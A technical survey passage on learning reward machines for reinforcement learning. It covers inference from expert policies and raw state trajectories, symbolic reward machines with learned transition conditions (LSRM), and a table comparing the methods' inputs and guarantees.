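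In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) infer a reward machine without seeing any rewards. They observe how an expert acts after each possible sequence of labels. They assume the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, which makes the optimal policy unique and gives every action some probability.

In the corridor, an expert in the middle cell usually goes right before it has coffee and left afterwards. The position is the same, so the difference must come from the machine state. In general, if π(a | s, σ) is the probability of action a in state s after label sequence σ, then

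π(a | s, σ) ≠ π(a | s, σ′) implies δ*(u₀, σ) ≠ δ*(u₀, σ′),

where δ*(u₀, σ) is the machine state after reading all of σ. Each such pair of sequences gives the solver a constraint, and the solver searches for the smallest machine that satisfies them all. A further step, inverse reinforcement learning, finds rewards that make the observed policy optimal.

The result is exact only up to *policy equivalence*. Two machines are policy-equivalent if their optimal policies produce the same behaviour after every possible history. For example, adding 5 to every reward in an endless task with γ = 0.9 raises every policy's return by 50 but changes no decision, so we can't tell from behaviour whether the rewards include the extra 5.

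Policy equivalence can also hide the steps of a task, because the method recovers only the memory that the behaviour requires. In CraftWorld, if the environment state includes the agent's inventory, the best action towards building a bridge depends only on that state, so the smallest equivalent machine has a single state. A machine built from the planning domain would show wood, iron and factory as separate stages, which a person may want to see.

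*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* also removes the labels. The solver is given only the environment states the expert has passed through and how it acts next. It must assign a symbol to each state and find the machine's transitions at the same time. This is possible because the same comparison applies to sequences of states.

The paper proves that sequences of length |S|·u²ₘₐₓ are sufficient, where |S| is the number of environment states and uₘₐₓ is an upper limit on the number of machine states. The proof runs the true machine and the learned one side by side. A longer sequence must repeat some combination of environment state, true machine state and learned machine state. Cutting out the loop between the repetitions leaves a shorter sequence with the same ending, so any mistake that appears in a long sequence also appears in a short one. For a 4 by 4 grid and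 at most four machine states, this length is 16 × 4² = 256 steps. There are far too many sequences of that length to examine all of them, so the paper adds an active version that requests longer sequences step by step.

The learned symbols have no names, so the solver may find that two cells have the same effect on the task, but a person has to recognise that they contain coffee machines. As with known labels, the answer is exact only up to policy equivalence. Both methods also assume that the environment's transition probabilities and the expert's policy are known. With limited demonstrations, two action frequencies can differ by chance and give the solver a false constraint.

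### Conditions on raw observations

*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* removes the labelling function by writing conditions on the environment state directly into the transitions. For example, a transition might require 5 ≤ x < 6 and 5 ≤ y < 6 instead of the label "left office". In each machine state, every possible observation must satisfy exactly one condition.

If the machine is given, a version of QRM called QSRM learns a policy for it. In tests, QSRM and QRM performed identically, as expected, because each condition serves the same purpose as a label. The practical advantage is that the program can use an ordinary environment that outputs only states and rewards. Someone still has to write the conditions, unless the program learns them.

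LSRM learns the machine and can also learn the conditions on its transitions. Like JIRP, it starts with one state and collects episodes whose rewards the machine predicts incorrectly. A solver then searches for a machine that fits these episodes, adding states only when necessary. In the more automatic version, LSRM-FT, the user supplies a template for the conditions, such as a box with unknown limits for each coordinate, and the solver chooses the limits. Each condition requires the observation to be inside its own box and outside the boxes of all other transitions from the same machine state, so that two transitions never apply at once.

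In one experiment, a robot in a 15 by 11 office visits two rooms and returns to its starting point, with rewards of 1, 2 and 10. LSRM-FT learned an optimal policy and a machine that gives the right rewards in every possible episode. In a continuous version of the office, the policy was good but not optimal, and the limits of one box were off by up to about 0.002. LSRM also performed well, though not optimally, in a driving task where a car had to climb the right-hand hill, return to the valley, almost stop, and climb the left-hand hill.

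LSRM provably learns an equivalent reward machine in the limit if every sequence of states occurs infinitely often and the template can express the true conditions. In a finite environment, it then also learns an optimal policy. Expecting every sequence to recur is unrealistic in a continuous environment, where the robot will hardly ever visit exactly the same positions twice. The versions with neural networks are also not guaranteed to learn an optimal policy.

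The template limits what the machine can express. A box compares each coordinate with a fixed number, so it can describe a room but not "the same cell as the coffee machine" if the coffee machine moves between episodes. That would require a template that compares the two positions. For camera images, a vision model is a more natural choice, because boxes around individual pixel values would seldom correspond to a useful fact.

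The table compares the inputs, outputs and guarantees of all these methods.

| Method | What must be given | What it produces | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARM-FM | task description, image, access to simulator variables | machine, labelling code, instruction for each state | optimal policy preserved only under conditions on the rewards, which a published machine violates |
| RM-VLM | task and environment descriptions, recorded images, some true labels to measure errors | propositions, machine, image classifier | no guarantee that the machine or labels are correct |
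| Ground-Compose-Reinforce | machine, propositions, labelled trajectories | classifier, estimates of progress, policy | no guarantee that the labels are correct |
| JIRP | labels and rewards | machine and policy | optimal policy in the limit, given long enough episodes |
| Shehab and colleagues | transition probabilities, labels, expert's policy, limit on machine size | smallest machine that explains the policy | exact up to policy equivalence |
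| *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* | transition probabilities, expert's policy after each state sequence, limit on machine size | unnamed labels and machine | exact up to policy equivalence |
| LSRM-FT | observations, rewards, template for conditions | machine with conditions on observations, policy | equivalent machine in the limit if the template is adequate; optimal policy in finite environments |
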